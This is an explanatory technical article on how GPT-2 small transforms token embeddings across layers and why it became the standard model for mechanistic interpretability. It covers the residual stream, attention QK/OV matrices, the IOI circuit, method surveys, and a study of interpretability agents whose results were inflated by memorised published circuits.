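# GPT-2 small as a test model for tracing how token embeddings change across layers

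## How GPT-2 small turns a token into a prediction

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It is the smallest of four models that share one design. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the training objective as predicting the next word in 40GB of internet text. OpenAI initially withheld the largest model for fear of misuse and released a much smaller one immediately.

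Later models write better than GPT-2 small, but it is still a standard test model in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps a person can follow. Anyone can download the weights and check every multiplication, but it is hard to work out what the multiplications do together. For each token, 768 numbers enter the first layer and 768 leave the last. Somewhere between those layers, a representation of the current token becomes a prediction of the next one.

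This section follows GPT-2 small as it processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines the model's internals to find out how it predicts "Mary".

### From text to vectors

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) built GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens by byte pair encoding, as described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced the model. The procedure starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several, and the vocabulary can encode any text because all text is a string of bytes. Unrestricted merging wasted slots on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so Radford and colleagues barred merges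 between different kinds of character, except for spaces. The token for a word in running text therefore usually includes the space before it, so " Mary" and "Mary" are different tokens.

The example sentence splits into fourteen tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, so that one prediction gives the whole answer.

Next, the model looks up two vectors for each token. The embedding matrix E has a row of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A position matrix P has a row of the same length for each of the 1,024 places that a text can fill, which is the most GPT-2 can take in at once. Training sets the numbers in both. Their sum is the starting vector:

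x₀ = E(token) + P(position)

"To" occurs twice in the sentence, once after "went" and once at the end. Both occurrences use the same row of E, so their initial vectors differ only by the position rows. The first "to" is followed by "the", while the last should be followed by "Mary". The layers must produce almost all of the difference between the two predictions.

### What a layer does

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, numbered from 0 to 11, and each makes two additions to the vector at every position. In the notation that D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, uses for the same model, slightly adapted, layer l computes

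yₗ = xₗ + Attentionₗ(LN(xₗ))

xₗ₊₁ = yₗ + MLPₗ(LN(yₗ))

LN is LayerNorm, a rescaling step described below. The vector x in these equations is the residual stream. Each block takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the original.

The attention block has twelve heads that work in parallel. To update the vector at the last "to", each head computes a 64-number query from that vector, and a 64-number key and a 64-number value from the vector at every position up to and including that one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then uses those weights to average the values, and an output matrix expands the average from 64 numbers to 768. A mask blocks later positions, so information from the second "John" can't reach the vector at "Mary".

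Textbooks usually describe joining the twelve heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the twelve products. They concluded that a head is best thought of as moving information from the stream at one position to the stream at another. Where it reads from and what it moves can be analysed separately, using the QK matrix for the first and the OV matrix for the second.

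An MLP has no access to other positions. It multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix that widens it to 3,072 numbers, applies a curve to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768:

MLP(v) = GELU(vW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The GELU curve leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Without it, the MLP's two matrices would be equivalent to a single linear map. The 3,072 intermediate values are the MLP's neurons. The MLP uses the same weights at all fourteen positions.

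The vector at the final "to" starts with no information about "Mary", and an MLP at that position can process only information already there. For the model to predict "Mary" correctly, at least one attention head must therefore bring over the name or information derived from it. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, a few heads in the late layers do this directly by attending from the final "to" to "Mary" and copying the name.

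### From the last vector to probabilities

After layer 11, the stream passes through one more LayerNorm and then the unembedding, a matrix that yields one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 reuses the embedding matrix E as the unembedding, so the logit of "Mary" is the dot product of the final, rescaled vector with the row of E that embeds "Mary" as an input token. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

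Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this type. The right name got a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The difference averaged 3.56, which means odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, and the right name's mean probability was 49%. At those odds, when "Mary" has about half of the probability, most of the other half goes to tokens that are neither name. Studies of this task mostly measure the difference between the two logits because it shows how strongly the model favors one name over the other, regardless of how likely it is to predict a name at all.

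GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which limits what it could predict without its layers. If the twelve layers added nothing, the token's embedding would go straight to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model can at best reproduce bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". But with a shared matrix, and leaving LayerNorm aside, the score of "Obama" after "Barack" must equal the score of "Barack" after "Obama", because a dot product is the same in either order. A token would also tend to score highly as its own successor, since few vectors have a larger dot product with it than it has with itself. In English, word order matters and tokens don't usually follow themselves, so GPT-2's layers have to make the scores depend on order and move the vector away from the token it started as.

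### The final vector as a sum

Nothing in the update equations overwrites the stream. Substituting each equation into the next gives, for any one position,

x₁₂ = E(token) + P(position) + (144 head outputs) + (12 MLP outputs) + c

where c is a constant, the sum of the attention blocks' bias vectors. The final vector is 158 vectors and a constant, added together. The same holds part of the way up: the stream entering layer 6 is the two embedding vectors plus whatever the heads and MLPs of layers 0 to 5 have written, with their share of the constant.

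In GPT-2, the stream remains a sum because Radford and colleagues moved LayerNorm to the input of each block, where it affects only the copy that the block reads. In the original GPT, LayerNorm came after each addition and rescaled the stream itself.

Most methods for tracing GPT-2 small rely on this sum. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products with each term, so a researcher can take the direction that favours "Mary" over "John" (the row of E for "Mary" minus the row for "John") and measure how much each of the 158 vectors contributes in that direction. Researchers can also delete a term, or replace it with the corresponding term from a run on another sentence, and rerun the rest of the network. Because the stream has the same 768 dimensions at every depth, they can also apply the final unembedding to the stream after layer 5 and see which words it favours.

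The terms do interact, though, because each head computes its output from a stream that earlier heads and MLPs have already altered. A head in layer 3 can matter a great deal to the answer by changing where a head in layer 9 attends, even if its own term has almost no component along the "Mary" direction. Terms can also cancel. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until another component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that do roughly this, removing what earlier layers had written.

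Reading the stream number by number does not help either. If one rotated the 768-dimensional space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave the same (LayerNorm aside), so there is no reason to expect the 412th number to mean anything by itself. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, adds that the training algorithm and numerical rounding do slightly favour the given coordinates. He also calls the stream a bottleneck. Halfway through GPT-2 small, 18,432 MLP neurons have written to a vector of 768 numbers, or 24 neurons for each number. Many pieces of information must therefore share the space, in directions that nobody knows in advance.

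The terms may also not be the right pieces to look at. The architecture defines 144 heads, but nothing in training required each one to have its own function. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 ICML paper, tests this on transformers trained on artificial sequences in which several independent factors each need a separate update. The models kept the factors in separate, orthogonal parts of the stream. The heads needn't follow the same division, because the task fixes only their combined contribution. These were not GPT-2 models, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2's heads are similarly mixed, but it is a reason to treat "head 9.6 does this" as a hypothesis even when the arithmetic behind it is exact.

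### Why the sum is not quite linear

LayerNorm takes a vector v and returns

LN(v) = g × (v − mean(v)) / σ(v) + b

Here σ is the standard deviation of the 768 numbers in v (with a tiny constant included to prevent division by zero), and g and b are learned vectors that rescale and shift each coordinate. GPT-2 small applies this normalization 25 times at each position, twice in every layer and once before the unembedding. This keeps the inputs to each block at a steady scale no matter how much the stream has grown.

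Nearly all of it is harmless to the accounting. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation and so is multiplying by g, and one can fold both into the matrix that comes next; b just adds a constant. The trouble is the division by σ, because σ depends on the whole vector. For the final LayerNorm, the logit of a token t comes to

logit(t) = (1/σ) × (uₜ·v₁ + uₜ·v₂ + …) + constant

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the terms of the sum and uₜ is the row of E for t with the mean subtraction and g folded in. Once the model has run on a sentence, σ is a known number and the split is exact. It is also the same σ for every term, so the relative sizes of the contributions don't depend on it.

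Removing one term can change the others, so the split doesn't predict the effect of removing it. Suppose a single head writes a vector so large that it doubles the final LayerNorm's σ. This halves every other component's contribution to every logit, even though those components' outputs haven't changed. Removing the head would double those contributions. The same thing happens at the other 24 LayerNorms, where the changed scale feeds into attention scores and GELUs.

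In practice, researchers either freeze σ at its measured value or ignore it. Wang and colleagues ignored it when they compared the outputs of individual heads with the directions for the two names, and acknowledged in a footnote that this left their dot products wrongly scaled. They had also tried approximating the LayerNorm, which was complicated and gave similar correlations. That is reassuring for those heads, but it doesn't bound the error in general. Researchers can also avoid the problem by retraining the model to work without LayerNorm.

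### How large GPT-2 small is

The dimensions above determine the model's size. The token embedding has 50,257 × 768 entries, or 38.6 million, and the position embedding has 1,024 × 768, or 0.8 million. In each layer, the attention block has 2.36 million parameters and the MLP has twice as many, 4.72 million. With the LayerNorms, the twelve layers have 85.1 million parameters. The model has 124.4 million in total, close to a third of them in the token embedding.

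Published parameter counts vary. Radford and colleagues gave 117 million, and many later papers copied that figure. OpenAI later added a note to its code repository saying that the original counts were wrong "due to an error", but didn't describe the error. The counts were probably calculated with the first GPT's vocabulary of 40,478 tokens instead of GPT-2's larger one, since doing so reproduces the old numbers for all four model sizes exactly.

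| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters, 2019 paper | Parameters, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 117M | 124.4M |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 345M | 354.8M |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 762M | 774.0M |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,542M | 1,557.6M |

Other discrepancies between parameter counts for this same network come from the shared matrix. Software that stores the unembedding separately will count its 38.6 million entries again and report 163 million. OpenVINO's *gpt-2* model page, which documents a version for Intel's software toolkit, lists 175.6 million. That matches the 163 million plus the entries of twelve stored 1,024 × 1,024 attention masks, which are fixed and so not really parameters. A count that leaves out both embeddings gives 85 million.

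However, the four sizes of GPT-2 were trained separately and differ in ability. Radford and colleagues measured 46% accuracy for the smallest model and 63% for the largest on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage that a person could complete only with at least 50 tokens of context. A finding about a particular layer or head of GPT-2 XL does not necessarily apply to GPT-2 small, which has a quarter as many layers.

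### Two things that "transformed" can mean

Asking how the model transforms an embedding can mean asking what information the vector at some position holds after a given layer, such as layer 3 or layer 8. This can be answered by comparing snapshots of the stream, x₀ to x₁₂. It can also mean asking which terms in the sum put that information there.

Knowing what a vector contains may not reveal which components wrote it. Suppose a snapshot at the last "to" shows "Mary" well ahead of "John" after layer 10. Wang and colleagues found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 push towards the right name there while head 10.7 pushes against it, but a snapshot shows only the net result. Likewise, knowing what head 9.6 writes reveals little about what else the vector contains. Showing that the model uses any of this information requires an intervention, because a vector can contain a fact that no later component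 reads.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searched trained transformer language models for the smallest set of parameters that could still make bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token, and found sets with less than 0.2% of the total. These parameters are mostly in the first MLP. The first layer of the subnetworks often rotates the vector sharply, so that it lines up with the next token instead of the current one, much as in the full models.

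## Why GPT-2 small became the standard model and which methods are used on it

Researchers could have learned to trace token vectors on almost any GPT-style model, because all of them build the final vector as a sum. GPT-2 small became the usual choice between 2019 and 2024, as different researchers added tools and findings that made it easier to study than the alternatives.

### From a staged release to a shared test case

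OpenAI released GPT-2 small in February 2019, the medium model in May, the large model in August and the XL model in November. For the first three months, people outside OpenAI had only GPT-2 small. Its modified MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and republish it.

At the time, most people who studied the insides of language models used probing, which meant training a classifier on a layer's activations to see whether it could recover, for example, each word's part of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the heyday of this work to 2016 to 2019 and says it produced a catalogue of the information present in activations. The catalogue didn't explain how a model produced that information.

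In August 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published the logit lens, which decodes the residual stream after each layer with the model's own unembedding. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) credits it as the first technique of this kind and notes that the original work used GPT-2. The method requires no training, so anyone with the weights could use it to see how a prediction develops across layers.

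"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., December 2021) analysed models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Its description of attention heads that read from and write to a shared stream also applied to GPT-2, and helped later researchers decide which parts to look for. It explained less about MLPs, which hold most of each layer's parameters.

Nanda had worked on the same team at Anthropic. After he left, he found that open-source software was good for using and training models but of little help in studying how they work internally, so he wrote TransformerLens. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates its code repository to 26 August 2022. The library puts a "hook point" around every activation, where a user can record or overwrite the value while the model runs. Its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* loads GPT-2 small and uses a short function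 to set the values of head 0.8 to zero on a 33-token text. The model's loss, its average penalty for wrong predictions, rises from 4.00 to 5.45. One short text can't establish what the head does, but such an experiment now takes little work.

The IOI paper appeared in November 2022, just over two months after the library. Wang and colleagues sorted 26 attention heads into seven classes and described their work as, to their knowledge, the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Anyone looking for a worked example in late 2022 therefore had very few to choose from, and this one used a model small enough to run on a laptop.

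In 2023 Hanna and colleagues traced another circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years with a later year (the "greater-than" task). *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) builds on both earlier circuits to explain how the model produces three-letter acronyms.

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released sparse autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small, and OpenAI released its own set in June. Researchers could then describe an activation as a short list of learned features without training an autoencoder themselves. Cunningham and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, had introduced the technique for language models in 2023 using other small networks. By mid-2024, as Barez and colleagues note, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters, and GPT-2 small was no longer at the frontier of this work.

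### What GPT-2 small offers that other models don't

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses GPT-2 small alongside Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 0.5B, which makes those three convenient to compare with it. Pythia, a family of models that the non-profit EleutherAI built for research in 2023, includes one of almost the same shape as GPT-2 small. The following figures come from the developers' specifications, except for the pairs, which are calculated.

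| Model | Access to weights | Attention heads | Pairs of heads | Main differences from GPT-2's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Open, modified MIT | 12 × 12 = 144 | 10,296 | none |
| Pythia-160M | Open, Apache 2.0 | 12 × 12 = 144 | 10,296 | Rotary positions; attention and MLP run in parallel; separate unembedding |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Open, Apache 2.0 | 24 × 14 = 336 | 56,280 | Rotary positions; gated MLPs; heads share keys and values |
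| Gemma 2 2B | Gated, Google's terms | 26 × 8 = 208 | 21,528 | As Qwen, and half of the layers attend only to nearby text |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gated, Meta's licence | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 523,776 | As Qwen, with a separate unembedding |

Researchers preferred GPT-2 to closed models such as GPT-3 because its weights are open, but that doesn't explain why it remained more popular than Pythia or Qwen, which are just as easy to download. Llama and Gemma are slightly harder to get because TransformerLens needs an access token to load them. GPT-2 small is a worse choice than Pythia for studying training, because OpenAI never released the model's training text or any intermediate checkpoints. EleutherAI released Pythia's training data and 154 checkpoints of each model.

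GPT-2 small's size is a better explanation, because it makes exhaustive experiments possible. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes one such experiment on the IOI task. The experimenters ran the model on one prompt, replaced the output of chosen heads at the last token with their output on a prompt with a different answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. Replacing a single head switched the answer in at most 7.3% of cases, and replacing a pair did so in at most 46.6%. A set of three heads reached 90%, so three is the smallest number of heads that can reach that rate.

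Even in GPT-2 small, such searches soon become impractical because there are 487,344 possible sets of three heads. The same paper reports that a 95% success rate takes at least four heads, but this minimum holds only within a limited pool of candidates. Counting each head separately at different positions in the text also multiplies the work, though not by much. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) considers every head at four positions in the IOI sentence, which gives 576 candidates.

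Testing every pair of heads in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 50 times as many runs as in GPT-2 small, and each run would need about 60 times as much computation, so the whole experiment would need about 3,000 times as much. Less exhaustive experiments on models of that size are practical. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, all run on a computer with one 48GB graphics card. GPT-2 small's weights take up about half a gigabyte, and a free cloud notebook is enough to experiment on them.

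Many models are smaller than GPT-2 small, but they do little that is worth explaining. *MIB* states that a model should perform a task well for an analysis of it to be meaningful. GPT-2 small meets this condition on IOI, where it almost always prefers the right name. *Beyond Patching* (2026) draws on eleven tasks from the interpretability literature, each with a GPT-2 and a Pythia version, so this modest level of ability doesn't distinguish GPT-2 from Pythia, its nearest rival.

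GPT-2's architecture also makes it easier to track what each component contributes. Its position vectors are one more term in the sum. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern models typically use rotary embeddings, which apply position to the queries and keys inside each attention head. Many also use gated MLPs, in which each neuron's value is a product of two quantities, so a researcher has to explain both. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, groups of heads share keys and values, which makes it harder to treat each head as a separate unit.

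Stanford's Mistral project retrained GPT-2 small five times with different random seeds. Unlike the original, these models divide the attention scores in layer l by l + 1 in addition to the usual scaling, so *Same behavior, different mechanism* had to account for this when running them.

GPT-2's advantage in software support has shrunk. TransformerLens could once load just over 40 models, according to its demo notebook, and the June 2026 version supports more than 9,000 from over 50 architecture families. Its *Getting Started* page says the older interface used one implementation for many GPT-style models, so that analysis code written for one would work on another once the model name was changed. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used this common interface to repeat a study of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B and then run the same experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Google's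 2024 release of SAEs for Gemma 2 is also much larger than any set for GPT-2.

Newcomers still start with GPT-2 small. The example code on the library's front page loads it, and in the recommended course, students write GPT-2 from scratch and then reproduce the IOI results.

The advantage of GPT-2 small that is hardest to match with another model is its stock of earlier results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) looked for published circuits in which researchers had described what the components do. Of the six it used, three are in GPT-2 small (IOI, greater-than and acronyms), one is in GPT-2 medium, one in Pythia-160M and one in LLaMA-7B, with none in Gemma or Qwen.

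A published circuit lets researchers test a method on components that others chose. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) mainly studies how models compensate when an experimenter alters some of their components, using fact-checking tasks in four models about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small. The authors selected the components in those experiments, and that selection could explain the results. They therefore repeated the test on GPT-2 small and IOI, where earlier work had already established the role of each head. Using a known circuit also settled in advance which heads the intervention could affect. The authors altered heads 9.6 and 9.9 and left out two other circuit heads in layer 9, because heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output.

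Wang and colleagues' circuit is also useful because they removed heads in groups as well as one at a time, and so discovered backup heads that take over when the main ones are missing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) uses their labels for these heads to show that patching heads individually ranks the backups too low. Without an independent record of which heads are backups, it would be hard to tell whether the ranking was wrong. *ObserverBench* (2026) similarly uses thirteen heads in three known groups to test how well the effects of interventions can be predicted, and explicitly claims no new circuit.

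### Which methods researchers use most

Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest count. The April 2026 edition of their survey ends with a table of 233 papers, most of which carry one label for the primary method of locating the relevant part of a model. Adding up the labels gives:

- magnitude analysis: 104 papers (45%)
- causal attribution: 58 (25%)
- probing: 27 (12%)
- gradient detection: 16 (7%)
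- vocabulary projection: 13 (6%)
- circuit discovery: 12 (5%)
- no locating method: 3 (1%)

Magnitude analysis ranks heads, neurons or features by a measurable quantity, such as how strongly they activate on certain texts. Causal attribution covers ablation and activation patching, in which an experimenter changes a component and measures the effect. Gradient detection estimates such effects from the model's derivatives. Vocabulary projection covers the logit lens and similar methods.

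Magnitude analysis's lead depends heavily on which papers the survey includes. The survey covers practical uses of interpretability, and 65 of its papers aim to make models more efficient to train or run, for instance by finding parts that can be removed. Magnitude analysis accounts for 51 of those 65. Among the other 168 papers, causal attribution leads slightly, by 57 to 53. Each paper also has only one label, so a paper that uses both the logit lens and patching is counted under a single method. Of the 18 papers about SAE features, 17 are labeled as magnitude analysis.

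The table includes Hanna and colleagues' greater-than circuit but not the IOI paper, and many of its entries concern much larger models, so it isn't a sample of work on GPT-2 small either.

A count from linguistics gives quite different results. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in language models, published up to July 2025. It classes 140 as mechanistic, but even in these the most frequent techniques are probing and behavioural tests, and only 19% use interventions. GPT-2 is a standard for tracing circuits in models that generate text, but not for language-model research as a whole. In the review, BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, supplies 30% of the results, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) supply 62%, so all sizes of GPT-2 together supply less than a third.

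Citation counts are less informative. In January 2026 the website Awesome LLM Papers showed 49 citations for the IOI paper by Wang and colleagues, without explaining which citing works it had counted. Any such total also mixes papers that use a method with papers that only mention it. A ranking by citations would underrate the logit lens, because it began as a blog post and many citation databases leave those out. Ecosyste.ms recorded 954 stars and 216 forks for the library in May 2024. Stars are bookmarks by GitHub users, and forks are copies of the code, which people can make for any purpose and use with any model.

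Sources can disagree about which paper introduced a method. The demo notebook credits activation patching to a 2022 paper from Meng and Bau's group, whose best-known experiments used GPT-2 XL. Haklay and colleagues trace it to two 2020 papers, one by Vig and colleagues and one by Geiger and colleagues.

| Method | Question it answers | Founding work | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Which tokens does the stream favour after a given layer? | nostalgebraist, 2020 | 13 of 233 papers, with other vocabulary projections |
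| Reading QK and OV matrices | Where can a head attend, and what would it write? | Elhage and colleagues, 2021 | No separate label in the survey |
| Activation patching and ablation | Which components does a behaviour depend on? | Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues, 2020, for patching | 58 of 233 |
| Circuit discovery | Which components and connections jointly produce a behaviour? | Wang and colleagues, 2022, for GPT-2 small | 12 of 233; 49 citations of the IOI paper, January 2026 |
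| Probing | Can a classifier recover a given property from a vector? | Several papers, mostly 2015 to 2017 | 27 of 233 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which learned features make up an activation? | Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | 18 of 233 study SAE features |
| Magnitude analysis | Which components have the largest activations or weights? | No single paper | 104 of 233 |

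None of these counts is specific to GPT-2 small, so they don't show which methods are used most on it. Recent papers that return to the IOI circuit lean towards interventions. *Same behavior, different mechanism*, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and *ObserverBench* all change the output of heads and measure the result. These four papers are only an illustration, and the circuit they all study was itself found through interventions.

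### The case against a standard model

GPT-2 small is weak by current standards, which limits the tasks it can be used to study. *MIB* warns that it may also rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from those of larger models trained on more data. For example, a more capable model might solve IOI with a general method for keeping track of people, while GPT-2 small relies on a trick based on repeated names. In that case, even a perfect account of how GPT-2 small solves IOI would not explain how the more capable model does.

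Some techniques also rely on features of GPT-2 small that many newer models have dropped, such as position embeddings added to the residual stream and separate keys for each attention head. Success on GPT-2 small is weak evidence that such a technique will work on another model, even if both models do the task in the same way.

Developers can also overfit their methods to the one network that everyone uses. An algorithm adjusted until it recovers the 26 published heads may be good at recovering only those heads. A familiar test can also become too easy. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a form of extra training meant to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, and checks the results against the published IOI roles. One check swaps the outputs of the name-mover heads between prompts and measures whether the answer changes as the published account predicts. The trained circuit scored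 0.995, a comparison circuit 0.985 and the unmodified model 0.995, so this check barely distinguished them. A check on the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name separated them better, so some parts of the published circuit are still useful for comparing methods.

### Language models that already know the circuit

Known answers help people test new methods, but they become a problem when the investigator is a language model trained on the literature. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the six published circuits to explain. For each component, the agent received 20 example prompts and a set of tools, including the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. It formed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments, examined the results and repeated the process until it settled on a description. GPT-5 then judged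 whether the description matched the one human researchers had published.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls and performed fairly well, though it didn't consistently match the experts. A simpler system did about equally well. It gave Claude one fixed batch of results to interpret and didn't choose any experiments itself.

The researchers then asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments. It listed the name movers as 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, and gave other groups of heads with their functions. Among the heads that detect a repeated name, it included 1.4, which is not in the published circuit. But its answer was accurate enough that a correct description of head 9.9 no longer proves that the agent discovered anything. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit.

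The memorisation was easy to miss because Claude never wrote during the analysis that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the published terminology, although the simpler system did call head 9.9 a "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes about the circuit, even though Claude could recite it.

To find out how much the experiments mattered, the researchers corrupted the results on the IOI task. They mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled version of itself and gradually increased the shuffled share. Both systems' performance barely changed up to a share of 70% and then fell substantially. A system working purely from memory should have been unaffected, so memory alone can't explain the descriptions. The stable performance up to 70% is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or may have recognized the pattern despite the noise.

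The published answers are also sometimes wrong. Earlier researchers had reported that head 2.6 in Pythia-160M attends to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. If the agent had been graded on agreement with the literature, it would have lost marks for a reasonable doubt.

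They propose a check that needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so good groupings should put interchangeable heads together. On the IOI circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21 on this measure (higher is better), the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. This tests only whether the groups are coherent, and a system could group heads correctly while describing their function wrongly. Agents could also be tested on the Mistral copies of GPT-2 small. Each copy started from different random weights, so a memorised list of head numbers should be of little use.

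### GPT-2 small as a model organism

Supporters of a standard model can reply that geneticists also rely on one, the fruit fly. Flies are cheap, quick to breed and already well understood, and each new result is worth more because it adds to the others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on their field's equivalent of the fruit fly. According to the paper, the ideal candidate would be open, cheap, easy to use, and representative of many systems and behaviours. It would have public training data, a repeatable training process and several versions from different random seeds. The paper lists GPT-2 among the models that meet only some of these conditions.

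A weak model can even be preferable. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which compares GPT-2 small to guinea pigs and white mice, tests whether such models learn natural languages more readily than artificial ones that no human could acquire. A much stronger model might memorize both, which would hide the difference. The paper also claims that experiments on GPT-2 small transfer easily to most language models because the architecture is similar. That claim is much less secure. Fruit flies are informative about other animals because they inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor, and biologists can check which ones. GPT-2 and Llama share a general design and a training objective, which might lead them to similar mechanisms but doesn't guarantee it. If their mechanisms differ, Rai and colleagues point out, researchers would have to start afresh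 for each model and each task.

Unlike fruit flies, all copies of GPT-2 small are identical, so when two groups disagree about head 9.6, they can rerun each other's experiments on the same weights. But replicating a result on this one model can't show whether it is typical of such models or an accident of one training run. The five Mistral models partly solve this problem. Stanford trained them with one recipe on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and varied the random seed, so researchers can check whether a result holds across several training runs.

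## What the weights show without running the model

Researchers can learn something about how GPT-2 small changes a vector by multiplying the model's weights together, without giving it any text. Elhage and colleagues worked out how to do this for the attention heads in their 2021 toy models. Their method doesn't depend on which sentences a researcher tests, but it shows only what a component could do with any input, not what it does with a particular one.

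### Two matrices for each head

An attention head in GPT-2 small has four weight matrices, each 768 × 64. W_Q, W_K and W_V produce its queries, keys and values, and W_O expands the result back to 768 numbers. Let xᵢ be the rescaled stream vector that the head reads at position i. The query there is W_Qᵀxᵢ, the key at position j is W_Kᵀxⱼ, and the attention score is their dot product divided by 8:

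score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ (W_Q W_Kᵀ) xⱼ / 8

The softmax turns these scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ. The head then adds to the stream at position i

output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_O W_Vᵀ) xⱼ

The four matrices therefore act only in pairs. The first product in brackets is the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends, and the second is the OV matrix, which determines what it writes when it attends there. GPT-2's bias vectors add a few more terms, but giving the stream an extra coordinate that always equals 1 absorbs them into the matrices.

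A head's QK and OV matrices are both 768 × 768, but each is the product of two matrices that are only 64 wide, so its rank is at most 64. An OV matrix responds to at most 64 independent directions of the stream at the source position and writes in at most 64 at the destination. Changes to the source in the remaining 704 directions do not affect the OV matrix's output. Running the model with the full products would be very inefficient, but they are easier to interpret than the separate matrices. Rotating a head's queries and keys together changes the individual numbers in them but leaves the QK matrix and every attention score the same, so a single number in a query has no meaning on its own.

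### From matrices to tables of tokens

The stream's own coordinates are arbitrary too, so the individual entries of a QK or OV matrix are still hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues solved this by multiplying each matrix by token vectors on both sides. If e(t) is the embedding of token t, which in GPT-2 also serves as its unembedding, a head has two tables:

QK table: e(current)ᵀ W_QK e(source)

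OV table: e(output)ᵀ W_OV e(source)

An entry in the QK table measures how strongly the head tends to attend from the current token to the source token. An entry in the OV table measures how much attending to the source token directly adds to the output token's logit. For a head that copies names, for instance, the OV entry with " Mary" as both source and output should be large.

Each table has 50,257 × 50,257 entries, or about 2.5 billion. Storing one at 32-bit precision would take about 10 gigabytes, roughly twenty times the size of the model. In practice, researchers compute only the rows they want or search for the largest entries.

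In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues read the two tables together as "skip-trigrams", patterns of the form "source … current output". For example, the source token "keep" and the current token "in" raise the probability of "mind". The tables also explained why these models make a certain type of mistake. Attention depends on the source and current tokens, but the output depends only on the source, so a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

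Most heads in these models used much of their capacity for copying. To detect this with one number, the researchers used the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens increases its own logits. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but the eigenvalues of 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were clearly skewed towards positive. The test isn't conclusive, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of some token when the head attends to it.

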